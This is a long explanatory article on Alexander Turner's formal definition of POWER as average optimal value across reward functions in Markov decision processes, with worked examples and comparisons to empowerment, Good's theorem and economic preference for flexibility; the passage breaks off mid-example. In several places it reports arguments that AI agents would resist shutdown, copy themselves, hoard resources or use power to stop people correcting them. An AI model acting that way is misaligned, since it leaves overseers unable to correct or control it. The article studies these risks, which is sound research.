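# Power as Average Optimal Value Across Many Reward Functions

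## Rewards, policies and acting before one knows what is valuable

Some AI researchers define an agent's power as its ability to achieve goals in general. They measure it by working out the best the agent could do at each of many possible goals, then averaging the results. Alexander Turner, who began this research as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and several colleagues made the idea precise and proved theorems about when agents with many different goals would do best by gaining power.

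The same average appears when an agent must act before it knows which goals it should serve, but expects to find out later. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) give the example of an Uber driver with no passenger. The driver cannot know where the next customer will want to go, but can head for a place from which a range of likely customers are quick to pick up. Similarly, the kitchen of an empty restaurant prepares for a range of orders before anyone has ordered. Money, fuel, spare time and working tools help with nearly every goal the agent might turn out to have, and people who collect them are also ordinarily said to be gaining power.

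*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a robotic factory assistant whose designers have given it a slightly wrong objective. They can correct the objective, but that won't repair any expensive equipment the robot has already broken. A robot that treated its instructions as provisional would have had a reason to leave the equipment intact. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue any goal once it is off, so the same caution that protects the equipment could also lead to harmful power-seeking.

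### States, actions and rewards

Turner's theory uses the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as everything on the screen in the video game Pac-Man. At each step the agent picks an action, and the transition probabilities determine how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier, so two games of Pac-Man with identical screens have the same prospects, however the players got there. Turner's MDPs have finitely many states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.

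*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that explains the theory informally, gives an example with five states. From *start* the agent can move to *candy* or to *wait*. From *wait* it can move to *chocolate* or to *hug* (hugging a friend). *Candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* are terminal, meaning that an agent that reaches one stays there forever. In this example, each move always leads to the chosen state. In general, an action only determines the probability of each possible next state, as when a driver who takes the motorway will probably reach the airport but may end up in a traffic jam.

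A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. From *start*, the agent can go to *candy*, wait and then take *chocolate*, or wait and then take *hug*.

A reward function is a rule that gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. Suppose, for illustration, that *start* is worth 0, *wait* 0.2, *candy* 0.6, *chocolate* 0.9 and *hug* 0.4. The agent collects the reward of whatever state it occupies, again at every step, so an agent in *chocolate* gets 0.9 over and over. To compare endless streams of reward, the theory multiplies each reward by a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on therefore scores

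R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + …

At γ = 0.5, a reward on the next step counts half as much as one now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, or what Turner calls "farsighted". The three courses from *start* have the following scores.

| Course | Score at γ = 0.5 | Score at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| *candy* forever | 0.60 | 5.40 |
| *wait*, then *chocolate* forever | 0.55 | 7.47 |
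| *wait*, then *hug* forever | 0.30 | 3.42 |

The optimal value of a state is the largest expected score that any policy can achieve from there, and a policy that achieves it from every state is an optimal policy. The optimal value of *start* is 0.60 for the impatient agent, who takes the candy, and 7.47 for the patient one, who waits for the chocolate. The optimal choice changes from candy to chocolate as γ rises past 4/7. At γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 8.3 for *wait* and 6 for *candy*, so under this reward function a patient agent would rather be in *wait*, although *candy* gives three times as much reward per step.

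Here a reward function stands for a goal. This usage is common in the field, but Turner and colleagues warn that it can mislead, because in the training of real systems a reward may be better understood as a signal that strengthens whatever computation led to it. Nothing guarantees that the trained system will pursue reward. In May 2023 Turner added a note to the informal post, standing by its narrow technical claims but calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) because of its unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. The mathematics does not depend on that dispute, since it concerns only what would be optimal for an agent with a given goal, not how any actual machine came by its goals.

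### Several candidate reward functions

A reward distribution is a probability distribution over reward functions. It can represent the agent's uncertainty about what it should do, or an observer's uncertainty about a goal the agent already has. Turner's usual example draws each state's reward independently at random from between 0 and 1.

Suppose exactly one of *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* is worth 1 per step, each is equally likely to be that one, and every other state is worth nothing. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step from the next one onwards is worth 9, or 8.1 if it starts a step later. An agent that will never learn which state is rewarded can do no better than use the average of the three reward functions, which gives one third to each terminal state. Candy then has an expected score of 3, while waiting and picking one of the other two gives 2.7, so the agent should take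 the candy.

If the agent instead learns the true reward just after its first move, candy is still worth 3, since the agent cannot leave. Waiting is worth 5.4, because in two of the three cases the agent will find that the good state is still within reach and go there. The moves and candidate rewards are unchanged, but the prospect of learning makes *wait* a much better choice than candy, even though *wait* has no reward of its own in any of the three cases.

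Turner's measure of power reflects this difference, as it is higher for *wait* than for *candy*. He writes it as POWER to distinguish it from the everyday notion. It is a state's optimal value averaged over the reward distribution, after subtracting the present state's reward and rescaling.

### From useful means to power

The formal work grew out of an older argument about advanced AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have given it these aims. It would pursue them because they help it play chess, which it can't do if it is switched off, for example. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) likewise said that having more resources,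 such as space, time, matter and free energy, helps with almost any goal. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless explicitly counteracted.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is something worth having for the sake of something else. Some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because people don't feel a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them serves most people's goals.

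Bostrom also attached conditions to his argument. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent without easy ways to gather them or turn them into something useful. Rivals of similar strength complicate the reasoning in ways he did not claim to understand. Even where the reasons hold, an observer cannot infer from them which particular actions the agent will take.

Critics have challenged his thesis for inferring that agents will pursue something from the fact that it would be useful for their goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about pursuit Goal Pursuit, and objects that many writers establish the first and merely assume the second. Agents have several goals at once and will not always sacrifice the rest to advance one of them. For example, most people do not steal, even though what a thief takes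 would be useful to nearly everyone.

The MDP framework partly answers this objection. A reward function covers every state, so it can penalize whatever an agent dislikes about a route to power, and an action is optimal only if it has the highest value with those penalties included. It remains an open question whether the agents people build will resemble optimal agents with the kind of reward functions counted in the theorems.

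Omohundro and Bostrom gave power itself little role. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that later writers singled it out, and that this is understandable because survival, resources, information and better cognition all make an agent more able to get what it wants. Keeping one's options open, another common entry on such lists, does the same. But listing useful things doesn't define power. An earlier formal treatment, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in 2016, divided the world into regions and set rules for how resources spent at one step yield new resources at the next. It didn't explain what makes something a resource.

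*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) starts instead with power as the ability to achieve goals in general. Philosophers would call this a dispositional view. Sattarov describes such a view in *Power and Technology*, where power is a capacity to bring about outcomes that someone can have without using. The definition fits the saying that money is power, and the fact that people lose power when they are tied up. It also explains why what counts as a resource depends on circumstances. Banknotes widen a person's choices in a city but would do nothing for a hermit near Alpha Centauri. The definition needs no separate theory of resources, because a resource is whatever puts the agent in a position to do well at many different goals.

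At the time, well-known researchers disagreed about whether machines would seek power at all. Some held that the worry projects a human urge onto software, and the psychologist Steven Pinker had written that "thinking does not imply subjugating". Turner responded by setting urges aside and asking what is optimal. His preprint covered MDPs in which the result of every action is certain, and it assumed that the rewards of different states are independent draws from the same distribution. Turner, Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli dropped both assumptions in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. The paper derives power-seeking from symmetries in the environment, proving that when these exist, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. "Most" here refers to a count of the ways of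 rearranging rewards among states, not to an estimate of which goals real machines will have.

### Two questions

The power theorems and the case of the waiting driver both involve average optimal value, but in the theorems an onlooker is uncertain about the agent's reward function, while in the driver's case the agent itself is. When an agent is uncertain about its own reward, whether acting well amounts to gaining power can depend on whether the agent would learn anything, as in the candy example. It can also depend on what the agent gives up in the meantime, since a driver who turns down a good fare to stay well placed for the next one may be making a mistake. Turner and colleagues add that if people share the environment, an agent that builds up its own power may use that power to prevent them from correcting it.

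Whether the theorems hold also depends on the environment, and equally on which states can carry reward and which moves are available. In the example, *wait* leads to two of the three terminal states. If all rewards are independent draws between 0 and 1, waiting is optimal for about two thirds of reward functions once the agent is patient enough. If only *candy* could carry a reward, every goal in the collection would favour taking it, however many states *wait* led to. The available moves matter in the case of someone who has to reach a randomly chosen point on Earth quickly. That person should probably start by driving to the nearest airport, but the post on convergent instrumentality notes that this isn't true for a traveller with a private jet that can fly anywhere.

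## How POWER is defined and calculated

An agent's score depends on how much time it spends in each state, which the environment constrains, and on how much each state is worth, which the reward function determines. The definition of POWER keeps them separate, so that one can vary the reward function while the environment stays the same.

### Visit distributions

A visit distribution lists the discounted time a policy spends in each state, starting from a given state. Visits are discounted like rewards, so a visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ. In the candy example, an agent that waits and then takes the chocolate spends one step in *start*, one in *wait* and all later steps in *chocolate*. Those later steps add up to γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1−γ). The calculation below uses γ = 0.9 and the rewards from earlier.

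| State | Discounted visits | Reward | Visits × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *wait* | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| *chocolate* | 8.1 | 0.9 | 7.29 |
| *candy* | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| *hug* | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.47, the same score as before. If **f** is the column of visits and **r** the column of rewards, the value of the policy is **f**ᵀ**r**, which means multiplying the columns row by row and adding the results. The visits always add up to 1/(1−γ), here 10, because the agent is in exactly one state at every step. If actions have random results, **f** holds expected visits.

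The set of all visit distributions available from a state s, written F(s), describes the agent's options there. *Start* has three, *wait* has two and *candy* has one. The optimal value of s is then the largest product that any of them gives:

V\*_R(s, γ) = max over **f** in F(s) of **f**ᵀ**r**

Some visit distributions never affect this maximum. For example, an agent that can remain in either of two states could also alternate between them forever, but that never earns more reward than staying in the better one. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is strictly the best for at least one reward function, and POWER depends only on the non-dominated ones.

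### Averaging over goals

The next step is to average the optimal value over the reward distribution D:

V\*_D(s, γ) = E_{R∼D}[V\*_R(s, γ)]

This is the average optimal value. The maximum comes before the average, so the agent can use a different policy for each reward function.

In the usual example, rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. An agent in *candy* collects a single draw forever, while an agent in *wait* can choose between *chocolate* and *hug*, so it will collect the larger of two draws forever. A single draw averages 1/2. The chance that two draws both fall below some number x is x², so the expected maximum is the integral of 1 − x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. With n draws, the same calculation gives n/(n+1), so three draws give 3/4.

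At γ = 0.9, the average optimal value of *candy* is therefore 10 × 1/2 = 5. For *wait* it is 1/2 for the present step plus 9 × 2/3 for the future, or 6.5.

These numbers need two corrections before they can measure power. One is to subtract R(s), the reward of the agent's current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* explains that power should reflect only an agent's ability to shape future states.

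The other problem is that the totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 they are already 50 for *candy* and 66.5 for *wait*, although the agent's choices haven't changed. Once the present step is gone, the remaining visits add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ). Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes them add up to 1, which gives the definition:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

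POWER is a weighted average of the rewards that an optimal agent would collect from the next step onwards. The next step has weight 1−γ, the one after it (1−γ)γ, and so on. At both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, *wait* has POWER 2/3 and *candy* has POWER 1/2. Because the formula averages amounts of reward, reward functions with larger numbers count for more. The formula also uses the best available policy, even if no real agent would manage to find it.

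### The left/right environment

The 2021 paper illustrates POWER with a small environment in which the agent can go left, go right or enter a terminal state. The left side has two states, here called *lower left* and *upper left*. The agent can stay in *lower left* indefinitely, but if it moves to *upper left* it must go straight back. The right side has a similar pair, *lower right* and *upper right*, except that the agent can stay in either.

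With independent uniform rewards, the terminal state has POWER 1/2, because the agent there receives the same randomly drawn reward at every future step. *Lower right* has POWER 2/3, because the agent can spend every future step in the better of two states.

*Lower left* takes more work. Let x be its reward and y the reward of *upper left*. If x is larger, the agent should stay and collect x at every step. If y is larger, it should alternate, collecting y on the first, third and fifth steps from now and x on the steps between. In both cases it gets the larger of x and y on the odd steps and x on the even steps. The weights of the odd steps add up to 1/(1+γ) and those of the even steps to γ/(1+γ), so

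POWER(*lower left*, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ)

| State | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| *Lower left* | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| *Lower right* | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An agent that cares only about the next step has equally good choices in *lower left* and *lower right*. The more patient the agent is, the more it matters that it can't stay in *upper left*.

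Larger environments usually have no simple formula for POWER, but one can estimate it by drawing many reward functions at random and averaging the optimal value for each. For small environments without randomness, Turner and colleagues published code that calculates it.

### How POWER behaves

POWER changes continuously with γ, including at 0 and 1, where its value is the limit of the formula. The optimal value doesn't jump even when optimal behaviour changes abruptly, as in the switch from candy to chocolate at γ = 4/7, because the two courses are equally good at the switching point. Because POWER is continuous, a state with strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 also has more for all γ close enough to 1.

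The *start* state of the candy example shows how POWER can vary with patience. There the agent compares the reward of *candy* with (1−γ) times the reward of *wait* plus γ times the better of *chocolate* and *hug*. Averaging the larger of these two quantities over uniform rewards gives

POWER(*start*, γ) = 2/3 + γ²/12

An impatient agent considers only the two states it could enter next, *candy* and *wait*, and has POWER near 2/3. A very patient agent effectively chooses among three terminal states and has POWER near 3/4.

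Turner proved in his 2019 preprint that, for independent rewards, counting the states the agent could be in after each number of steps and taking the expected maximum reward for each count gives an upper bound on POWER. He also proved that this bound is exact in certain very regular environments. From *start*, the agent could be in two states after one step and in three after any larger number, which gives 2/3 + γ/12. This is slightly higher than the true POWER because an agent that goes to *candy* for a good first step gives up *chocolate* and *hug*.

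For any reward distribution, POWER also can't exceed the expected reward of the best state in the environment. POWER reaches this bound if the agent can move to any state in one step with certainty and then stay there. In the candy example the bound is 5/6, since there are five states, but even a patient agent in *start* gets only 3/4, because it can't stay in *start* or *wait*. At the low end, when rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, a state's POWER equals the average reward if and only if the state offers just one visit distribution.

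Having to wait before making a choice lowers POWER. Under the same assumption about rewards, if an agent has no choice for k steps and then arrives in a state with POWER p, its POWER now is (1−γᵏ) times the average reward plus γᵏp. The 2019 preprint compares a state where the agent must wait one step before choosing among three terminal states with a state where it can immediately choose between two. With uniform rewards, the first state has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3, because at lower values the delay reduces POWER by more than the third option increases it.

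If an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step and rewards are between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1−γ)/γ. An agent in the worse state can spend one step moving to the better one and then do as well as if it had started there, and one step makes little difference to a patient agent. For example, at γ = 0.9 the POWER of *upper left* and *lower left* differs by less than 0.01, well within the bound of 0.11. So where every move is easy to undo, a patient agent has about the same POWER everywhere, and large differences come from moves that are slow or impossible to reverse.

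### Which actions seek power

Power-seeking is a comparison between two actions available in the same state. Action a seeks more POWER than action b if the expected POWER of the next state is higher after a than after b. At *start*, waiting seeks more POWER than taking the candy because it leads to a state with POWER 2/3 instead of 1/2. An action that led to either of those states with equal probability would have an expected next-state POWER of 7/12, so it would rank between the two.

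If power-seeking meant raising POWER above its current level, a perfectly patient agent (γ = 1) could never seek power in an environment without randomness. Turner showed that, under these conditions, a state has at least as much POWER as any state the agent can reach from it. Moving can only remove options, since the agent could already reach anything it can reach after the move. In the candy example, at γ = 0.9, the agent's POWER falls from 0.734 at *start* if it waits, though it falls further if it takes the candy.

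The definition doesn't imply that an agent will take the action that leads to more POWER, or that this action is optimal. That depends on the reward function.

### Dependence on the reward distribution

The subscript in POWER_D matters because a state can have high POWER under one reward distribution and low POWER under another. In the left/right environment, suppose D contains only one reward function, which gives 1 to the terminal state and 0 to every other state. The terminal state then has POWER 1, the maximum, even though the agent has no choices there. *Lower right* has POWER 0 because the agent can't reach the terminal state from it.

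*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that POWER mixes up control with luck, because a state that gives the agent a lot of reward regardless of what it does will have high POWER. The objection is correct about POWER's numerical values, since subtracting R(s) removes only the present reward and leaves in any future reward that the agent would get anyway. Even with uniformly distributed rewards, an agent in a terminal state has POWER 1/2, not 0. However, when all states draw their rewards independently from the same distribution, luck contributes equally everywhere, so differences in POWER come only from what the agent can do.

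Early versions of the paper relied on this assumption, so they could subtract a state's average reward instead of R(s). Turner admitted that he could prove little of interest without it, because a suitably chosen distribution can make almost any part of an environment attractive. The 2021 paper addresses this by also considering what happens when rewards are swapped among states.

### Comparison with empowerment

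Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a well-known predecessor of POWER, called empowerment, in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe, and it doesn't involve rewards. Formally, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next n actions and the state n steps from now. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If each action's result is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent could reach in n steps, so four reachable states give 2 bits.

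Turner and colleagues criticised empowerment in an appendix because someone has to choose the horizon n, which the agent's discount rate γ doesn't determine. The choice can matter a great deal. In one environment they give, empowerment alternates between two values as n goes from odd to even, so it has no limit as n grows, whereas POWER always has a limit as γ approaches 1.

They also object that empowerment considers only where the agent ends up. In a simplified version of their example, an agent passes through one of two rooms and then enters one of two terminal states. In one building, each room leads to a different terminal state, so choosing the room also determines the terminal state. In another, both rooms lead to both terminal states. Empowerment is 1 bit in either building for every n, because there are always two places the agent could be. But the agent can always pick both the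 better room and the better terminal state only in the second building. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is about 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

Turner later wrote in his dissertation that POWER "seems better" than empowerment as a measure of an agent's power. According to the appendix, however, empowerment could be adjusted to handle these cases, perhaps by measuring influence over whole trajectories (the sequences of states the agent passes through). Researchers have since made such changes. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) develops a version for agents that adjust their actions to what they observe along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also allows for feedback and measures influence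 over the trajectory. Its version would give 1 bit for the first building and 2 bits for the second, where four different routes are possible.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed horizon with a discount rate. They looked at the agent's state at a random time, stopping with probability 1−γ at each step, and asked how much information that state carries about which of several policies the agent was following. They also proved a link to rewards for the case where there are finitely many states and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. If the agent picks the best of its policies for each reward function, its average reward is at least about half the information, measured with natural logarithms. This average has much the same form as POWER, so high empowerment guarantees a certain ability to do well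 at randomly chosen goals.

However, the guarantee is only a lower bound, and the two quantities can rank states differently. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which the agent can reliably reach either of two destinations with one from which it can aim at any of three but often misses. Empowerment is higher in the first state, while the average best reward is higher in the second. The guarantee also fails when there is a continuous range of states and similar states have similar rewards. An agent that could reach a huge number of distinguishable positions, all very close together, would have enormous empowerment but almost nothing to gain from choosing well.

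Measuring empowerment over whole trajectories doesn't solve this problem either, because it still counts influence over things that nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and a robot that controls which parts of an interface respond. The robot can give the person seven switches that do nothing useful, or let them go to whichever goal they have. Over three steps, the switches provide 9 bits of empowerment, because at each step the person can flip one switch or none. Access to the goals provides only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches and leave every goal out of reach. In 1,000 randomly generated environments without such traps, the researchers also compared empowerment with a score based on the person's chances of attaining each goal. The two measures ranked states similarly but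 far from identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

POWER would avoid the mistake with the switches if the reward distribution covered only the four goals, but it would assign value to the board too if every arrangement of the switches had its own independent reward. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* credits empowerment with needing no assumptions about which rewards are likely, but objects that a measure with no connection to reward can't measure what people can still attain by their own standards.

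## Why finding out the reward later makes options valuable

POWER averages the results an agent would get by choosing the best policy for each reward function. The agent can expect that average only if it will know the true reward function when it chooses. Otherwise, it must choose one policy for all the reward functions, and the best such policy may leave it with almost no options.

### Averaging before or after choosing

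Write V^π_R(s, γ) for the value of following policy π from state s under reward function R. An agent that will never learn which reward function is true can expect at most

max over π of E_{R∼D}[V^π_R(s, γ)]

Average optimal value has the same two operations in the opposite order:

E_{R∼D}[max over π of V^π_R(s, γ)]

So the agent that never learns gets the maximum of an average, while average optimal value is an average of maxima.

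The maximum of an average is easy to simplify. A policy's value is **f**ᵀ**r**, and the visits **f** are the same whichever reward function is true, because the agent can't adapt to something it never finds out. Averaging over D therefore affects only **r**:

E[**f**ᵀ**r**] = **f**ᵀE[**r**]

E[**r**] is the expected reward function, which gives each state its average reward. Every policy's expected value under D equals its value under E[**r**]. The agent should therefore act as if it knew E[**r**] were the true reward function, and POWER plays no part in its choice. Turner and colleagues use the same step in their analysis of agents that learn their reward after a delay, and note that as the expected delay grows without limit, the agent can't do better than maximise E[**r**].

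Only the expected reward function under D matters to an agent that never learns its actual reward function. Suppose *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* are each worth exactly 1/3 per step. The expected reward function is the same as in the earlier case, where one of the three was worth 1 and the others 0, so the agent takes the candy in both cases (at γ = 0.9). But the POWER of *wait* is 1/3 when the rewards are certain and 2/3 when they aren't.

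"Never learns" must also rule out learning from experience. If the agent could see how much reward it was getting and leave a low-reward state, where it went next would depend on the true reward function, and **f** would no longer be the same for every reward function.

Average optimal value is at least as large as the highest average value that any single policy achieves. For any reward function, the optimal value is at least as large as the value of any particular policy π. This remains true after averaging both over D, even when π is the policy with the highest average value. The two averages are then equal only if π is optimal for every reward function in D, except for a set with total probability zero. Otherwise, the difference is the value to the agent of learning the reward function before it chooses a policy. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information.

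The agent's expected score also depends on when it learns the reward. When only one terminal state is good, an agent at *start* that learns which one just after its first move can expect a score of 5.4. If it learns before moving, it scores 9 when the good state is *candy* and 8.1 when it is either of the others, for an average of 8.4.

### A closed room and a corridor

Suppose an agent must choose between a closed room and a corridor. It knows that the closed room gives a reward of 0.8 per step. The corridor leads to n other rooms, whose rewards per step are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent can't leave any room after entering it, and it is patient enough that the time spent in the corridor doesn't matter.

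If the agent always learns the rewards before it has to pick a room, the corridor is worth n/(n+1) per step, the average of the highest of n draws. With four rooms, the corridor is exactly as good as the closed room, and with five it is better. If the agent never learns them, the corridor is worth 1/2 no matter how many rooms there are, because it can only pick one at random.

Now suppose the agent learns the rewards in time with probability q, and otherwise learns nothing. The corridor is then worth

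1/2 + q(n/(n+1) − 1/2)

This exceeds 0.8 when q is greater than 0.6(n+1)/(n−1).

| Rooms off the corridor | Worth if the agent learns in time | Probability of learning needed to beat 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | impossible |
| 4 | 0.800 | impossible (a tie at q = 1) |
| 5 | 0.833 | above 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.909 | above 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.952 | above 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.990 | above 0.61 |

If q is 0.6 or less, no number of rooms is enough. Even if the agent always found a room worth almost 1 when it learned the rewards, it would still have to pick at random at least 40% of the time.

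The corridor's POWER is n/(n+1) regardless of q, because it is calculated as if the agent always picks the best room. With 100 rooms and q = 0.5, the corridor has POWER 0.99 but is worth only 0.745 to the agent, so the agent should take the closed room. Maximising POWER would be a mistake here, even though the agent is uncertain about its reward and has a fair chance of learning it.

The agent must also be patient enough for the corridor to be the better choice. If there are five rooms, the agent always learns the reward in time, and the step in the corridor gives no reward, then γ must be above 0.96. Otherwise, the loss from the one-step delay outweighs the gain from a better room.

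The probability q doesn't matter when only an onlooker is uncertain about the agent's goals. Tarsney, for instance, represents this uncertainty with a randomly generated utility function, but the agent knows its goals and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Averaging the maxima is then correct without any assumption about what the agent will learn later.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good gave a general argument for the value of information in a three-page note. Leonard Savage had also proved the result, and Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note.

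Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof step by step. A person can choose now among acts A₁ to Aₙ, or first learn the answer to some question and then choose among the same acts. Let P(Eₖ) be the probability of answer Eₖ, and EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) the expected utility of act Aⱼ given that answer. Choosing now is worth

max over j of Σₖ P(Eₖ) EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

and learning first is worth

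Σₖ P(Eₖ) max over j of EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

Someone who learns the answer before choosing an act can pick a different act for each answer, so their best expected value is at least as high as that of someone who must choose first. If the answer reveals the whole reward function and the acts are policies, the best expected value from learning first is the average optimal value, and the best from choosing first is the highest average value of any single policy.

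The argument also applies when the agent learns less. Suppose the agent in the corridor learns only whether each room is worth more or less than 1/2. Rooms in the upper half average 3/4 and rooms in the lower half average 1/4. With five rooms, the chance that at least one is in the upper half is 31/32, so the corridor is worth about 0.734. That is much better than 1/2, but the closed room is still better. Because the agent can't tell one upper-half room from another, adding rooms can never make the corridor worth more than 0.75. So the agent needs to consider how much it will learn as well as how likely it is to learn anything. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extended Good's result to evidence that changes a person's probabilities without making anything certain.

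Good's theorem concerns free information about a fixed set of acts. It doesn't imply that the agent should enter the corridor, because entering means giving up 0.8 per step.

Even free information can do harm if some further assumptions fail. One of Schwarz's examples is a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader would enjoy the novel more, but could first look up who the villain is, which would spoil it. In another example, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes a person would take without any hint, and has put $1 in that box. Left alone, the person can expect to get the dollar. Someone who has seen where the money went then offers a note naming the box, but the note has a 10% chance of being wrong. A person who reads the note will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. (This assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they bring about.)

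Neither problem arises in the corridor. Learning a room's reward doesn't change that reward, whereas learning the villain's name changes what the novel is worth to the reader. An MDP of the reader's case would have to include the reader's knowledge in the state, and looking up the plot would then move the reader to a state with worse prospects. The rewards in the corridor also don't depend on how anyone expected the agent to choose.

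### Preference for flexibility

Economists reached the same average by studying consumers and planners who don't know their own future tastes. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans described a 1962 paper of his, published in 1964, as an attempt to formalise a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. In the discussion, he spoke of a decision maker who gives up some immediate satisfaction to "leave open more doors in the future". Such a planner might build machinery that can make many kinds of goods, even though more specialised machinery would be cheaper if the planner already knew what to produce. Koopmans thought the idea important in practice but difficult to formalise, and said his own attempt "did not carry very far".

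*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) formally models a person who first chooses a menu and later chooses one item from it. Someone who already knows they will want fish has no reason to prefer a menu of fish and steak to a menu of fish alone. Kreps allowed the menu with both to be strictly better than a menu of either one alone.

Besides a consistent ranking of all menus, he assumed two things. A menu is at least as good as any menu contained in it. And if adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first brings none either. For a finite set of items, he proved that such a person ranks menus as if by the formula

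V(A) = Σₜ max over x in A of uₜ(x)

where each t is a possible future taste and uₜ(x) is the utility of item x under that taste. The person behaves as if uncertain about their tastes but sure to know them by the time they choose from the menu.

Average optimal value has the same form. If D contains finitely many reward functions, then

V\*_D(s, γ) = Σ_R D(R) max over **f** in F(s) of **f**ᵀ**r**

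The menu is F(s), the set of visit distributions available from s. Each visit distribution is an item, each reward function is a taste, and the utility of an item is D(R)**f**ᵀ**r**. Both of Kreps's conditions hold. Adding visit distributions to a set can't lower the maximum utility for any reward function. If adding them doesn't raise the maximum for any reward function, then adding them to a larger set that contains the first won't either.

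However, Kreps's conditions guarantee that one menu is at least as good as another only when the first contains the second. Ignoring the present step, *wait* offers *chocolate* and *hug* while *candy* offers only itself. Neither menu contains the other, so a preference for flexibility alone wouldn't be enough to rank *wait* above *candy*. *Wait* has more POWER in the earlier examples because of how D distributes rewards.

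Kreps also reasons in the opposite direction from Turner and colleagues. He starts from a person's choices among menus and constructs tastes that would explain them, while they start from a given D and calculate the value of each state. Choices among menus usually can't reveal D. For example, if two tastes are equally likely, doubling all the utilities of one has the same effect on the ranking of menus as making that taste twice as likely as the other. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) criticizes existing representations for being unable to separate tastes from beliefs, and addresses the problem by letting choices among menus depend on outside information.

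Later economists learned more about a person's possible future preferences by observing more of their choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) showed that the set of these preferences is essentially unique when the menus contain lotteries instead of certain outcomes. Menus of lotteries are closer to an MDP, since multiplying a visit distribution by (1−γ) gives a lottery over states, whose value is its expected reward. Ahn and Sarver combined choices among menus with the later choices from them, which also identifies the probability of each future preference.

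Dekel and colleagues also allow for a person who prefers a smaller menu, such as a dieter who would rather not be offered cake. POWER can't represent this preference because it assumes the agent chooses optimally from whatever options it has, so an extra option never hurts.

### Irreversible choices

Environmental economists asked when to take an action that can't be undone, such as flooding a valley. Arrow and Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that the chance of learning more about future benefits gives a decision maker a reason to wait. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

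Suppose a landowner can develop a valley now or wait and decide next decade. Developing now earns 1 this decade and 6 the next. Waiting earns nothing this decade, but next decade the owner can either develop the valley and earn 6 or leave it untouched, which will be worth either 10 or 0 with equal probability.

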